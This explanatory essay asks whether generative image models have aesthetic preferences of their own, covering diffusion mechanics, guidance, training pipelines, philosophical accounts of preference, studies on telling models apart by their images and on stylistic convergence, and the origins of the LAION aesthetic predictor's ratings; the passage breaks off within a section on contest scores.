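# Do Generative Image Models Develop Aesthetic Preferences of Their Own?

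## How do image models work, and what would count as a preference of their own?

Text-to-image models generate new pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Nano Banana. When the prompt is loosely worded, their pictures tend to share a polished, softly lit, symmetrical and pleasant look. Whether this look reflects a preference of the model's own depends on how the model makes pictures and on what counts as a preference.

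The prompt "a photo of flowers" is underspecified. It gives a subject but leaves style, light, mood and composition open, so it could be satisfied by a tulip drooping in a jam jar, a field of poppies at noon, or a blurred snapshot of a supermarket bouquet. The finished picture still has to have some light and some composition. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek et al., 2026) uses this prompt as an example of an implicit decision, in which the model fills in missing details from patterns in its training data. A model's default style, or house style, is the look its pictures have when the prompt contains nothing about style.

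### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, and many newer ones use a close variant, flow matching. Both turn random noise into a picture in small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the different formulations are all based on a learned velocity field, a rule that gives the direction in which to move any partly noisy picture next.

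Flow matching is the easier of the two to write down, and *Steering Fields* (2026) contains a compact version of the recipe. Training starts from a captioned picture, which an autoencoder (a separate network that compresses images) reduces to a smaller array of numbers, z₀. The computer also draws an array of pure random noise, z₁, and blends the two:

zₜ = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁, with t between 0 and 1

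As t rises, the blend moves in a straight line from the picture to the noise, in the constant direction z₁ − z₀. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the caption c, and outputs V, an estimate of that direction. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error, ‖V − (z₁ − z₀)‖², over many pictures and noise samples.

To generate an image, the computer goes the other way, starting with fresh noise at t = 1. It computes V, takes a small step towards t = 0, and repeats. After a few dozen steps, the other half of the autoencoder expands the result into a full-size image. The prompt influences every step through c. The network's weights and the starting noise determine whatever the prompt leaves open.

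A useful baseline is a network that has learned its task perfectly and generates images in very small steps. For a given caption, it would produce each kind of picture as often as that kind appears with the caption in the training data. If nine in ten photographs captioned "flowers" were sunlit, about nine in ten outputs would be too. The training data would explain this default without any need to attribute a preference to the model.

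Image models seem to settle some of the details a prompt leaves open early in generation. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, part-way through its 28 steps. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question might be what colour the letter is. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, which suggests that the model had largely settled them by then. Textures, clothing, hair and colours became readable later. A wrong answer at step 6 does not prove that the detail was still open, since the language model may have missed it. But lighting is a large part of any house style, and it seems to be in place while the picture is still mostly a blur.

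Zaleska and colleagues looked for where in the network this happens. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a separate classifier to label them by gender, and tested which layers' activations best predicted the label. Layers that relate parts of the image to one another (self-attention) did better than layers that relate the image to the prompt (cross-attention). That makes sense, because a prompt that never mentions gender gives the cross-attention layers no information about it. They hypothesize that random hints in the starting noise, such as a hairstyle or lipstick, spread through self-attention until the whole picture is consistent with them.

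They also found that a model's activations differ depending on whether it adds a feature unprompted or because the prompt asked for it. A simple classifier could tell the two cases apart with 89% accuracy for "a younger person", but only 62% for "a man" and 57% for "a sad person", where guessing would give 50%. They mostly measured people's visible attributes, so the results apply to polish or soft light only by analogy.

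### Guidance

Most diffusion models do not run the plain procedure above. They add classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to trade variety for quality. During training, the software blanks out the caption on a random share of examples, so that a single network learns to denoise both pictures with a given caption and pictures in general. At each step of generation the computer then makes two predictions, with the prompt and without it, and combines them:

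ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(z, c) − w·ε(z)

Here ε(z, c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε(z) is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance strength. Ho and Salimans's network predicts noise, but the same method works for networks that predict velocities. At w = 0, guidance has no effect. As w grows, each step moves further towards the features that distinguish pictures with this caption from pictures in general. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted the method.

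Ho and Salimans measured the drawback of guidance on small images of everyday objects and animals. They used the Inception score, which rises when a classifier can recognise the pictures confidently, and the FID, which falls as the generated set comes to resemble the real one. Without guidance, the Inception score was about 54 and the FID 1.8. Slight guidance (w = 0.1) improved both. At w = 4, the Inception score reached 260 but the FID rose to 26, meaning that individual pictures were very recognisable but the set as a whole was far from the range of real photographs. Strongly guided samples also had saturated colours, which Ho and Salimans mention only in passing.

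*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) gives a toy example in which guided samples bunch together in the centre of the data and the outliers vanish. In Ho and Salimans's toy example, with three overlapping classes, the samples of each class move away from the other two and crowd into a smaller region. Guidance reduces the range of samples in both cases. For "a photo of flowers", one would expect more unmistakable bouquets and fewer pictures of flowers on a wet grave. Some of the gloss in a default picture may therefore come from the guidance strength, w, which an operator can change without retraining the model.

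### The order of training

Accounts of how developers train generators often mention two kinds of auxiliary model. An aesthetic predictor is a small model that scores how much people would like an image. Developers use it mainly to filter training data, and the best-known example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. A reward model is trained on human choices between images, usually pairs generated from the same prompt. Developers use its scores to tune a generator or to rank generators.

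*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes the full training sequence for a family of models from the image-generation company Krea. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, starting with billions of captioned images at low resolution and moving to smaller sets at higher resolution. During this stage, the network learns what things look like and how captions relate to pictures. After pretraining, and before any tuning towards preferred pictures, the generator is called a base model. Krea then trains it in an intermediate stage on sources its staff picked for their quality and range of styles.

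The team then fine-tunes the model on a small set of highly aesthetic images that people selected by hand. The team says this is meant to "further bias the model toward aesthetically desirable directions", and reports that it also helped with the oversaturated colours and odd textures of earlier versions. Next comes preference tuning, which uses pairs of pictures in which one is judged better. Training widens the gap between the model's probabilities of producing the better and the worse picture, relative to a reference model, which is a copy from before preference tuning. Krea used machine-made pairs first and then judgements from its own staff.

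In reinforcement learning, the generator produces pictures, reward models score them, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Krea used separate rewards for general aesthetics, prompt following, legible text and the absence of structural errors such as extra fingers. The aesthetic reward had the most influence. Krea fitted it with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the pictures' scores. Distillation, the optional last stage, trains a faster version of the model that needs only a few steps.

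It can be hard to separate a model's weights from the settings around it. Krea ran reinforcement learning with guidance switched off and found that unguided pictures soon came much closer to guided ones. Distillation also builds guidance into the fast model. An effect that began as an adjustable number can therefore become part of the network. Krea also uses a prompt expander, a language model that rewrites a short request into a long caption before the generator receives it. Lee and colleagues warn that such expanders can collapse into "a single safe, high-reward house style". If a product returns the same soft light for every request, the cause may be text that the user never sees.

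### What "preference" might mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". People discussing image models use the word more loosely, for at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The least demanding sense of preference is a statistical default, meaning that over many runs of the same underspecified prompt, some kinds of picture turn up much more often than others. In typical examples from *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), "a doctor" yields a man in a white coat, "a wedding cake" a tall white tiered one, and "a child" a smiling child outdoors in neat clothes. The paper calls this attribute hallucination, which it formally defines to cover any attribute that the prompt does not imply. Taken literally, that includes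 every generated picture, because every picture contains details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of a cake. A default also requires regularity, which one can show by running the prompt with several hundred different noise samples, labelling the results and counting them.

One also needs something to compare the count with. Zaleska and colleagues measure bias as the distance between the observed shares and a reference distribution. An even split is an obvious reference for gender, but style has no such reference. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) contrast their work on aesthetics with research on demographic fairness for this reason, since there is no correct proportion of gloomy pictures.

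A look is a persistent default if it survives attempts to change it; appearing often is not enough. There are two ways to test this, and one is to prompt the model for a different look. Guo and colleagues wrote prompts that explicitly request blur, poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotion, and checked whether the pictures changed accordingly. This test needs a control for ability, because a model might fail to draw a sad face simply because it can't. As a control, they ran the same prompts through related models with less aesthetic tuning, which followed them reasonably well.

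The other way is to start from many different inputs and see whether the results converge. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025) found that Midjourney returns near-identical pictures for unrelated prompts, and confirmed the pattern in an analysis of over 750,000 images. But a generator has to produce something even when the prompt contains terms it has never learned, so these stock pictures may just be what it produces when the prompt carries no usable information. Convergence from prompts that the model can clearly interpret would be better evidence of a persistent style.

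Preference as ranking is closer to the philosophers' definition. It requires a model that can take two pictures as input and rank one above the other. The obvious test is to give the model pairs that fit the prompt equally well, then check that its choices stay the same when the pictures are swapped and that they form a consistent ordering, so that a model which ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. A reward model that gives each picture a single number passes this last check automatically, but the check is informative for a vision-language model that compares both pictures together and picks one. A sharper test uses pairs in which the prettier picture doesn't match the prompt. Guo and colleagues gave reward models a prompt for an unattractive picture, together with one image that matched it and one that was merely prettier, and recorded which scored higher.

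An ordinary diffusion model generates images but cannot compare them, so it cannot show a preference by ranking them. The probabilities it assigns to different images could be used to rank them, but that ranking would only reflect the model's statistical default. Reward models do rank images, but they are separate networks. Systems that combine a language model with an image generator can both make images and judge them, and it is an open question whether the images they rank highest resemble the ones they make.

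In the most demanding sense, a preference is a goal that a system pursues across situations. Evidence for it would have to come from a system with some room to act, such as an agent that writes its own prompts, inspects the results, edits and tries again. An experimenter could remove the "soft light" setting and see whether the agent gets the same effect another way, for instance by moving the scene to dusk. The experimenter could also test whether the agent returns to the look after an interruption, and whether it accepts extra steps or a worse fit to the request to get it. Convergence on one look would not be enough, because a system can reach the same result every time without pursuing it, just as a marble always rolls to the bottom of a bowl but does not go around an obstacle to get there.

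### What "of its own" might mean

If a model has a preference in one of these senses, calling that preference the model's own makes a further claim, usually that it doesn't belong to someone or something else.

The claim that a model has a preference of its own may mean that its look does not simply reproduce how common things are in the training data. Testing this requires comparing outputs with the training set, or at least a fair sample of it, caption by caption. If 60% of the flower photographs are sunlit and 95% of the generated ones are, frequency alone does not explain the extra 35 points. They still may not reflect anything like taste, because guidance produces this sort of exaggeration by simple arithmetic.

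The claim may also be that the developer did not choose the look. Evidence for this comes more from documents, selection criteria and staff memories than from pictures. Krea's report gives clear examples of both chosen and unchosen looks. Its staff hand-picked beautiful images to push the model towards beauty, so they chose that quality, at least in outline. During pretraining, however, the model also developed a tendency towards flat-coloured backgrounds and stray borders. Nobody wanted these, and the team built filters to remove the images responsible. The tendency still came from the data, so a look can be the model's own in the sense that nobody chose it, even though the model learned it from existing images.

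Finally, the claim may be that the people whose ratings shaped the model do not share the taste. To test this, researchers can show those people, or others like them, the tuned model's default pictures next to alternatives. If they prefer the alternatives, training has produced a taste that differs from theirs. The taste may also be an average that fits no single rater. Guo and colleagues argue that alignment of this kind serves "an imaginary, abstract person" built from mean preferences. It is debatable whether matching no individual's taste makes such an average the model's own.

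### Can behaviour alone establish a preference?

Nearly all the tests above observe what a model does. Whether behaviour alone can establish a preference is an old dispute, and economists have written the most about it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of this view in 2008. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) summarises their view as the claim that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.

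This behaviourism is attractive because it relies only on what anyone can check, and because it applies to anything that chooses, without requiring us to decide first which things have minds. On this view, consistently scoring one kind of picture higher is enough for a reward model to have a preference for it. Generators are harder to fit to the definition, which requires a selection from a set of options, because a generator draws at random from an enormous range of possible pictures and returns a different one each time. A behaviourist would have to look at how often it produces each kind of picture, or else treat the whole procedure as one choice.

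Dietrich and List defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real states that help to explain choices. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Things can also exist without being observable, as electrons do. Dietrich and List add that a science's evidence tends to grow as its instruments improve. This applies rather well to image models, since researchers can now read and alter a generator's internal activations, as Zaleska and colleagues did. A mentalist would still want an argument that what researchers find there is a preference.

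Another objection, which the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A person's choice of degree course depends on what she wants and on what she thinks the course will lead to, and we cannot tell the two apart from the choice alone. A glossy picture of flowers is ambiguous in the same way. It might reflect something like a liking for gloss, or it might equally reflect a learned association between short prompts and glossy pictures, which is closer to a belief about what such prompts mean. Mentalists also point to preferences that no choice could reveal, such as a preference for one lottery outcome over another. Many of them would exclude machines from the start. In the encyclopedia's account of their view, machines, like plants and institutions, may behave as if they choose but lack the states of mind that preferences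 consist of.

Functionalists reject both positions. They hold that a preference is whatever plays the right role, such as weighing up alternatives and prompting action, whether in a human, an animal or a machine. On this view, preferences are real to the extent that the best theory of the behaviour needs them. For an image generator, the question is then whether attributing a preference to the model predicts anything about its pictures that one could not already predict from the training data, the guidance strength and the reward scores.

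## Do image models have recognisable default styles, and are the styles converging?

People who use image generators often complain about an "AI look". In a typical portrait, the skin is waxy, the background is softly blurred, the colours are bright and saturated, and the subject is centred. Hobbyists and professionals say this about Midjourney, Google's models and OpenAI's models, and some write long prompts to avoid it. Krea built a 2025 model, FLUX.1 Krea, to avoid the look. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reported that researchers who let image models run in a loop compared the results to "visual elevator music".

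Early users had different complaints. Frauenfelder (2022) wrote in *Mark's Midjourney (2)* that Midjourney made things "look monstrous by default", so he often asked it for macabre scenes. Some users of DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, found its pictures tackier than those of the model it replaced, though they granted that it followed complex prompts better and drew fewer extra limbs.

Impressions like these tend to mix up two claims. There is much better evidence that each model has a recognisable style than that the styles are becoming more alike.

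### Midjourney's default style

Midjourney's makers wanted it to have a particular style, at least in broad terms. 80 Level's *Midjourney Founder Talked about Its Art Style, Copyright & What AI Is* reports that the founder, David Holz, told The Verge in an August 2022 interview, "We definitely want it to not look like photos." Holz said a realistic version might come one day, but he did not want it to be the default. The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO*, from the same year, likewise describes the model as optimised for appealing artistic motifs.

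Holz and the developers did not know, though, why the model favoured blues and oranges or why it kept drawing two particular faces. One was a woman's, which users nicknamed Miss Journey, and the other was a square, imposing man's. The company chose the painterly style, but the palette and the recurring faces were unplanned results of training.

The look has also changed since 2022, when the style was "whimsical and abstract and weird", a description that hardly fits the glossy pictures people object to now. Even so, *David Holz*, a short profile for TIME (Pillay, 2025), still described Midjourney's products as "known for their distinctive style".

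Midjourney also lets users adjust how strongly its house style affects a picture, through a setting called stylize that defaults to 100. Users report that lower values weaken the style but can make pictures less coherent. Another setting, weird, defaults to 0, and higher values move pictures further from the usual look. Midjourney's familiar style therefore comes partly from the model and partly from the default stylize value the company chose.

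### Can people recognise a model from its pictures?

*Spot the Pipeline* (Disley, 2026) tested whether experienced users of ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, could tell which of five named tools had made a picture. Each participant saw 25 pictures, one at a time, and chose a tool for each. The pictures came from five prompts that left style open: a portrait of a person, a cosy living room, a city street on a rainy night, a bowl of fruit, and a small robot on a desk. Participants had no practice round and saw no example pictures. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

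The 15 people who finished averaged 30.7%, or between seven and eight pictures out of 25. That is better than they would plausibly have done by luck (p = .006), but most of the success came from two tools.

| Tool | Relation to Stable Diffusion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | None | 48.0% |
| Z-Image Turbo | None | 45.3% |
| SDXL base | Official Stable Diffusion XL model | 24.0% |
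| JuggernautXL v9 | Community version of SDXL | 22.7% |
| RealisticVision v5.1 | Community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12.0% |

Participants mistook RealisticVision for Juggernaut 28% of the time, more than twice as often as they identified it correctly. They mistook Juggernaut for Z-Image 27% of the time. They found the tools easiest to identify from portraits, and did no better than guessing with the fruit bowls. People who spent more hours a week generating images did better, but longer experience with the tools made no clear difference. Disley concludes that the large number of downloadable models does not guarantee a comparable variety of looks.

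This is a pilot study, and its results are fragile. Each tool contributed only five pictures, so one odd picture could change its score a lot. Thirty people started, but half dropped out, mostly near the beginning, and 18.9% of the dropouts' answers were correct before they left. Those who stayed were probably more confident. The task also required people to know the tools by name, so it could miss those who saw that two pictures differed but didn't know which tool made which.

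The participants' correct answers may not reflect style, either. Disley points out that they could have used sharpness, telltale errors or how closely a picture followed its prompt, and prefers the term "output signature". They could also have used colour. The two most recognisable tools are accelerated models, which generate a picture in a few steps, and *DefaultShift* (2026) found that repeated samples from accelerated models concentrate on particular colours. Someone who generates images every day might learn those colours without noticing.

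Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether people can tell models apart without knowing their names. Each of 69 participants studied nine sample pictures from each of two unnamed models, then sorted ten new pictures by model. They got 62.6% right, where guessing would give 50%. Another 61 people did the same task with a one-sentence hint to compare style, texture and background, and got 71.6% right. The differences are visible but modest, and people often focus on the wrong features.

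### Can software recognise it?

Software does far better. Peng and colleagues used the four open models ranked highest on a public leaderboard in June 2026 (HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512). They generated 16,000 pictures from prompts of the form "a photo of" plus an object, and trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, to name the source. The classifier made no mistakes on 200 kinds of object it had not seen in training. A new classifier, trained on the same pictures shrunk to 2 × 2 pixels, still got 84.7% right, against 25% by chance. Only four blocks of average colour remain at that size, so the models must differ in overall colour and brightness as well as in fine detail.

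The team then looked for the features that distinguish one model's images from another's. Thirty-eight texture measurements were enough to identify the model with 99.8% accuracy. The outline of the main object alone gave 59.5%. Qwen-Image drew larger objects than the others, and HunyuanImage used a wider field of view.

The test closest to the everyday meaning of style used captions. Three vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, described each picture's style and background, and a simple classifier predicted from the descriptions alone which image model had made the picture. It was correct 66–69% of the time with descriptions of style and 71–72% with descriptions of background. HiDream's backgrounds tended to have windows and brick, FLUX.2's to be warm, HunyuanImage's to be sunlit, and Qwen-Image's to be dark and green. The prompts hadn't asked for any of these features,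 so they are statistical defaults of each model.

Guidance does not account for the differences between models, at least at strengths from 2 to 6. In the same experiment, Peng and colleagues ran FLUX.2 at guidance strengths of 2, 4 and 6, and separately varied the number of steps. They compared the average pictures using CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. Changing these settings moved FLUX.2's average by 0.008 to 0.025, whereas the other three models' averages were about 0.16 to 0.17 away.

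The same holds for models that people use through chat assistants. Peng and colleagues collected pictures from GPT-Image-2.5, Nano Banana 2.1, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro. With only 157 training pictures per model, the texture measurements identified the source 98.3% of the time, and 97.3% of the time after the team added the four open models. The team got the pictures through APIs and the Poe service, so the test would miss any look that a chat app adds by expanding the user's prompt.

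Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, tried a simpler method on more models. They had 22 models each generate 30 pictures for each of 280 prompts from a public leaderboard, then averaged each model's pictures into a single point in a network's feature space. Assigning a new picture to the nearest point identified the model that made it 91% of the time. The method works because a model's pictures for one prompt resemble each other more than they resemble other models' pictures.

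How well the pictures separated the models depended heavily on the prompt. Pictures for "oil painting" or "anime portrait" separated them well, while generic subjects such as "city street" and "landscape" separated them poorly. This is slightly surprising, since one might expect a house style to show most when the prompt leaves style open. Perhaps the models really do depict landscapes in similar ways. But a vague prompt also lets one model's pictures vary more in subject, which would blur the boundaries between models even if their styles were quite different. The score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

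Much of this evidence concerns fingerprints rather than style. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, identified 25 models with 98.9% accuracy from small patches of each picture, and traced the result to a local, low-level signal. That signal is useful for forensics but has little to do with visible traits such as waxy skin.

Models can also be identified by the subjects they draw by default. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, used prompts such as "a photo of a cheesy baked good", which don't specify exactly what to draw, and compared how often each model produced each option. They traced all 13 modified models they tested to the right base model. On *CSF*'s distance scale, models from unrelated families were mostly 0.6 to 1 apart, while a version of SDXL tuned on human preferences was only about 0.2 from the original. At least some default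 subjects seem to come from the base model and survive later tuning, which would help explain why Disley's participants struggled to tell SDXL from Juggernaut.

### Are the models' ranges getting narrower?

A Utrecht University master's thesis, *Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3.5. It uses five controlled sets of prompts and measures how similar the images are with CLIP, DINO and DiffSim. DINO comes from a network trained on images without captions, while DiffSim uses features from inside a diffusion model. Song, Liu and Shou (2025) report in *DiffSim* that their measure matches style better than the other two.

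The thesis found only weak aesthetic tendencies in the early versions and stronger ones in the later versions, especially when prompts gave little guidance. SDXL had the most pronounced default style, with pictures from different categories resembling one another. SD3.5 behaved similarly but sometimes less strongly, so the tendencies did not strengthen steadily with each version. SDXL's consistency is compatible with Disley's finding that people could barely recognise it, because a model can have a very consistent style and still be hard to identify if closely related models produce similar pictures.

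Pictures that users had shared online showed the opposite trend. Those from SDXL-based models varied more in style than those from models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The thesis suggests that fine-tuned versions, better control and users' own habits may explain this. In a related finding, *DIMCIM* (2025) reports that models could easily produce certain uncommon attributes on request but failed to do so by default.

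Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested a wider set of thirteen open models from 2022 to 2025. They generated pictures of 200 kinds of object with each model, trained classifiers on those pictures alone, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompts gave only the object's name, newer generators produced worse training data. The same happened with object detectors. A detector trained on real photographs had an average precision of 20.2, compared with 11.9 for one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures and 3.1 for one trained on Qwen-Image's.

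To find out why, they measured density and coverage. Both use a small neighbourhood around each real photograph in CLIP's feature space. Density counts how many generated pictures fall inside these neighbourhoods. Coverage is the share of real photographs with at least one generated picture in their neighbourhood. High density with low coverage means a model makes plausible pictures but keeps making the same few kinds. Many of the generators that did worst as sources of training data had this pattern. Detailed captions, written from real photographs, raised coverage considerably, which means much of the narrowness depended on the short prompt.

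Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe this as a collapse to "a narrow, aesthetic-centric distribution". The narrowing is well supported for these models, but calling it "aesthetic" is mostly interpretation, since neither measure tests whether the remaining pictures are prettier. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were exceptions, with low density as well as low coverage, which suggests that their pictures were unlike the real photographs rather than bunched among them. Defects in fine texture also contributed to the poor results. The comparison used an unusually low guidance scale of 2, whereas *CSF*, for example, ran the older Stable Diffusion models at 7.5. Strong guidance reduces variety, so the older models may have been narrower in everyday use than they look here.

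There is less evidence on whether different companies' models share the same defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) gave neutral prompts to GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, and had a vision-language model rate how stereotyped the pictures were on a scale from 0 to 5. All four averaged between 3.1 and 3.5. This is a shared tendency in what the models depict, but it is little evidence of shared defaults in lighting or composition.

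### How models can be distinct and still look alike

If pictures were rated for gloss from 0 to 100, photographs taken by people might range from 5 to 95, while one model's pictures might all fall between 80 and 82, another's between 84 and 86, and a third's between 88 and 90. Software could tell the three models apart every time, but together they would cover only a tenth of the scale, and a person glancing at their pictures would notice only that they were all glossy.

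The same point holds with any number of features. For a given prompt, and with equally many pictures from each model, the total variance of the pictures splits into two parts:

T = W + B

W is the average variance within each model's pictures, B is the variance between the models' averages, and their sum, T, measures the range of the whole group. How easily the models can be identified depends mainly on B/W. If every distance between pictures halves, T falls to a quarter, but B/W stays the same and the models remain just as easy to tell apart. If W shrinks while B stays the same, T falls but the models become easier to identify. Near-perfect identification is therefore not evidence against the complaint, and it could partly result from a loss of variety within each model.

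Classifiers also learn only what differs between models. If all four of Peng and colleagues' models blurred every background equally, "blurred" would not appear on a list of words that distinguish them. The studies that show most clearly that models have individual styles therefore cannot detect a style that all the models share.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test for convergence by adapting a measure from research on text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 language models, picked out the 50 most similar answers, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If image models were converging, the equivalent count for images should rise from year to year.

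Such a count needs a fair baseline, however. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) showed that answers to the same prompt score as similar even when they express different ideas, with 20–32% of such pairs passing the original paper's threshold for convergence. The paper's own same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained, but far less than a comparison with unrelated prompts would suggest. The same problem applies to pictures. Two photographers who both shoot flowers will produce similar images, so the similarity among generated images should be compared with theirs.

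The more direct measure is coverage, the share of human-made pictures that have a generated picture close to them in *style*, calculated for all the leading models together. A researcher would fix a set of underspecified prompts and gather a large collection of human-made pictures of the same subjects, including snapshots, paintings and deliberately ugly work. Each year's models would generate equal numbers of pictures at their default settings, and the researcher would calculate their combined coverage of the collection. The coverage achieved by an equally large sample of other human-made pictures would show how high a share is realistic. Adamkiewicz and colleagues come closest to this, but they scored each model separately, compared the results only with photographs, and used features that mix style with subject matter.

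The choice of features would need checking against human judgement. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. People compare how varied sets of pictures are on one named attribute at a time, such as the colour of apples. The same method could cover light, sharpness or framing.

If pooled coverage fell over several years without a matching fall in the human sample, that would show that the models' default styles together cover less of the range than they used to. If each model's own coverage fell while pooled coverage held steady, the models would be narrowing in different directions, and someone tired of one model's look could still avoid it by switching to another.

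## What does filtering training images by an aesthetic score select?

If models from different companies do share a look, one possible cause is that their developers chose training images in similar ways. Many developers use an aesthetic predictor to discard the images it rates least attractive before training. LAION, a non-profit that publishes free datasets and models, released the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor in 2022. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, wrote it. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, links to 5.86 billion web images, each with a caption from the page where it appeared.

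### How the predictor scores a picture

The predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It works in two steps, as Schuhmann explained in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022). First, CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents what the picture shows and roughly how it looks. A much smaller network then turns the embedding into a score. Schuhmann tried several designs for this network and chose a linear one, which amounts to a weighted sum:

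score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + b

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the numbers in the embedding. Training sets the weights, w, and the constant, b, so that the scores come close to people's ratings. Some more complicated designs predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann preferred the linear one because ranking LAION-5B with it gave the most appealing results "in our subjective view".

The score doesn't depend on a picture's caption or on what the picture is for. Because the score is a plain sum, a given shift in the embedding adds the same number of points to any picture. If soft light shifts the embeddings of a nursery and a bombed street in the same way, both scores rise equally, though many people would want soft light only in the nursery. LAION used the same idea to steer image searches with an earlier version of the predictor. Its search page could add the average embedding of high-scoring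 pictures to the user's query.

A developer who filters by score must also choose a threshold. Of the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions, 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. A threshold of 4.5 keeps about half the images, 5 keeps about a quarter, and 6.5 keeps only about one in 3,800.

### Which versions of Stable Diffusion used it

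Schuhmann wrote that the first Stable Diffusion model trained on the images scoring 5 or more. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that built the model, also lists an unfiltered first stage. Details of later versions come from Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* and Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base* page.

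| Version | Starting point | Aesthetic score of training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | From scratch | No filter |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | Above 5 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | Above 5 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 5 or more |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 5 or more |
| 2.0 | From scratch | 4.5 or more |
| 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.5 or more |

Version 1.5 was trained for about 1.54 million steps, including its predecessors' steps, and about 1.11 million of them used filtered images. None of these versions used the 6.5 threshold. Researchers mostly use the 6.5 set for smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning generators and testing new training methods.

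### Whose ratings it learned from

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) worked out how Schuhmann made the predictor. They used public material such as code repositories, dataset pages and an unlisted YouTube video, which they found through LAION's Discord server. The ratings came from three places.

About 60% of the images (255,530) are from Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a dataset that Murray and colleagues collected in 2012 from the photography contest site dpchallenge.com. Each photograph has about 210 votes on average. Taylor and colleagues infer that the voters were largely western photographers, because the site is in English and less than a third of the world's population was online at the time.

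Another 34%, or 146,372 images, are from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. Volunteers made these images with early AI generators through a bot on Discord and rated them there. The 50 most active of the 294 raters gave 87.4% of the ratings. Most images have a rating from only one person. John David Pressman, who built the dataset, warned in its documentation that the raters were mostly western AI developers and enthusiasts whose taste would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

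The remaining 26,730 images are from LAION-Logos, which LAION collected so that the predictor could score pictures containing text. Eighteen volunteers rated them, and most pictures again received one rating.

Schuhmann also decided by eye how to combine the three datasets, including each one once in the training data because that was best "from [his] subjective taste". In the video, he asked for volunteers to improve the predictor and admitted that he had lost some of the code. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

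Thoukydidis and hlky (2023), in *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, called the existing datasets of ratings "limited" and announced that users of a free image-generation service would rate more pictures in return for priority in the queue. This would have produced many more ratings, but from much the same kind of people. Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, objected to this narrow range of raters. He argued that such systems spread the taste of "a very select group of people" and called for ratings from the Global South and from people who do not use image generators or even computers.

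### Why contest scores mislead

Schuhmann described the predictor as estimating how much people like an image, but voters in the AVA contests judged how good an image was for the contest's theme, such as skyscapes. The votes come from dpchallenge and are comparable within a contest but not between contests.

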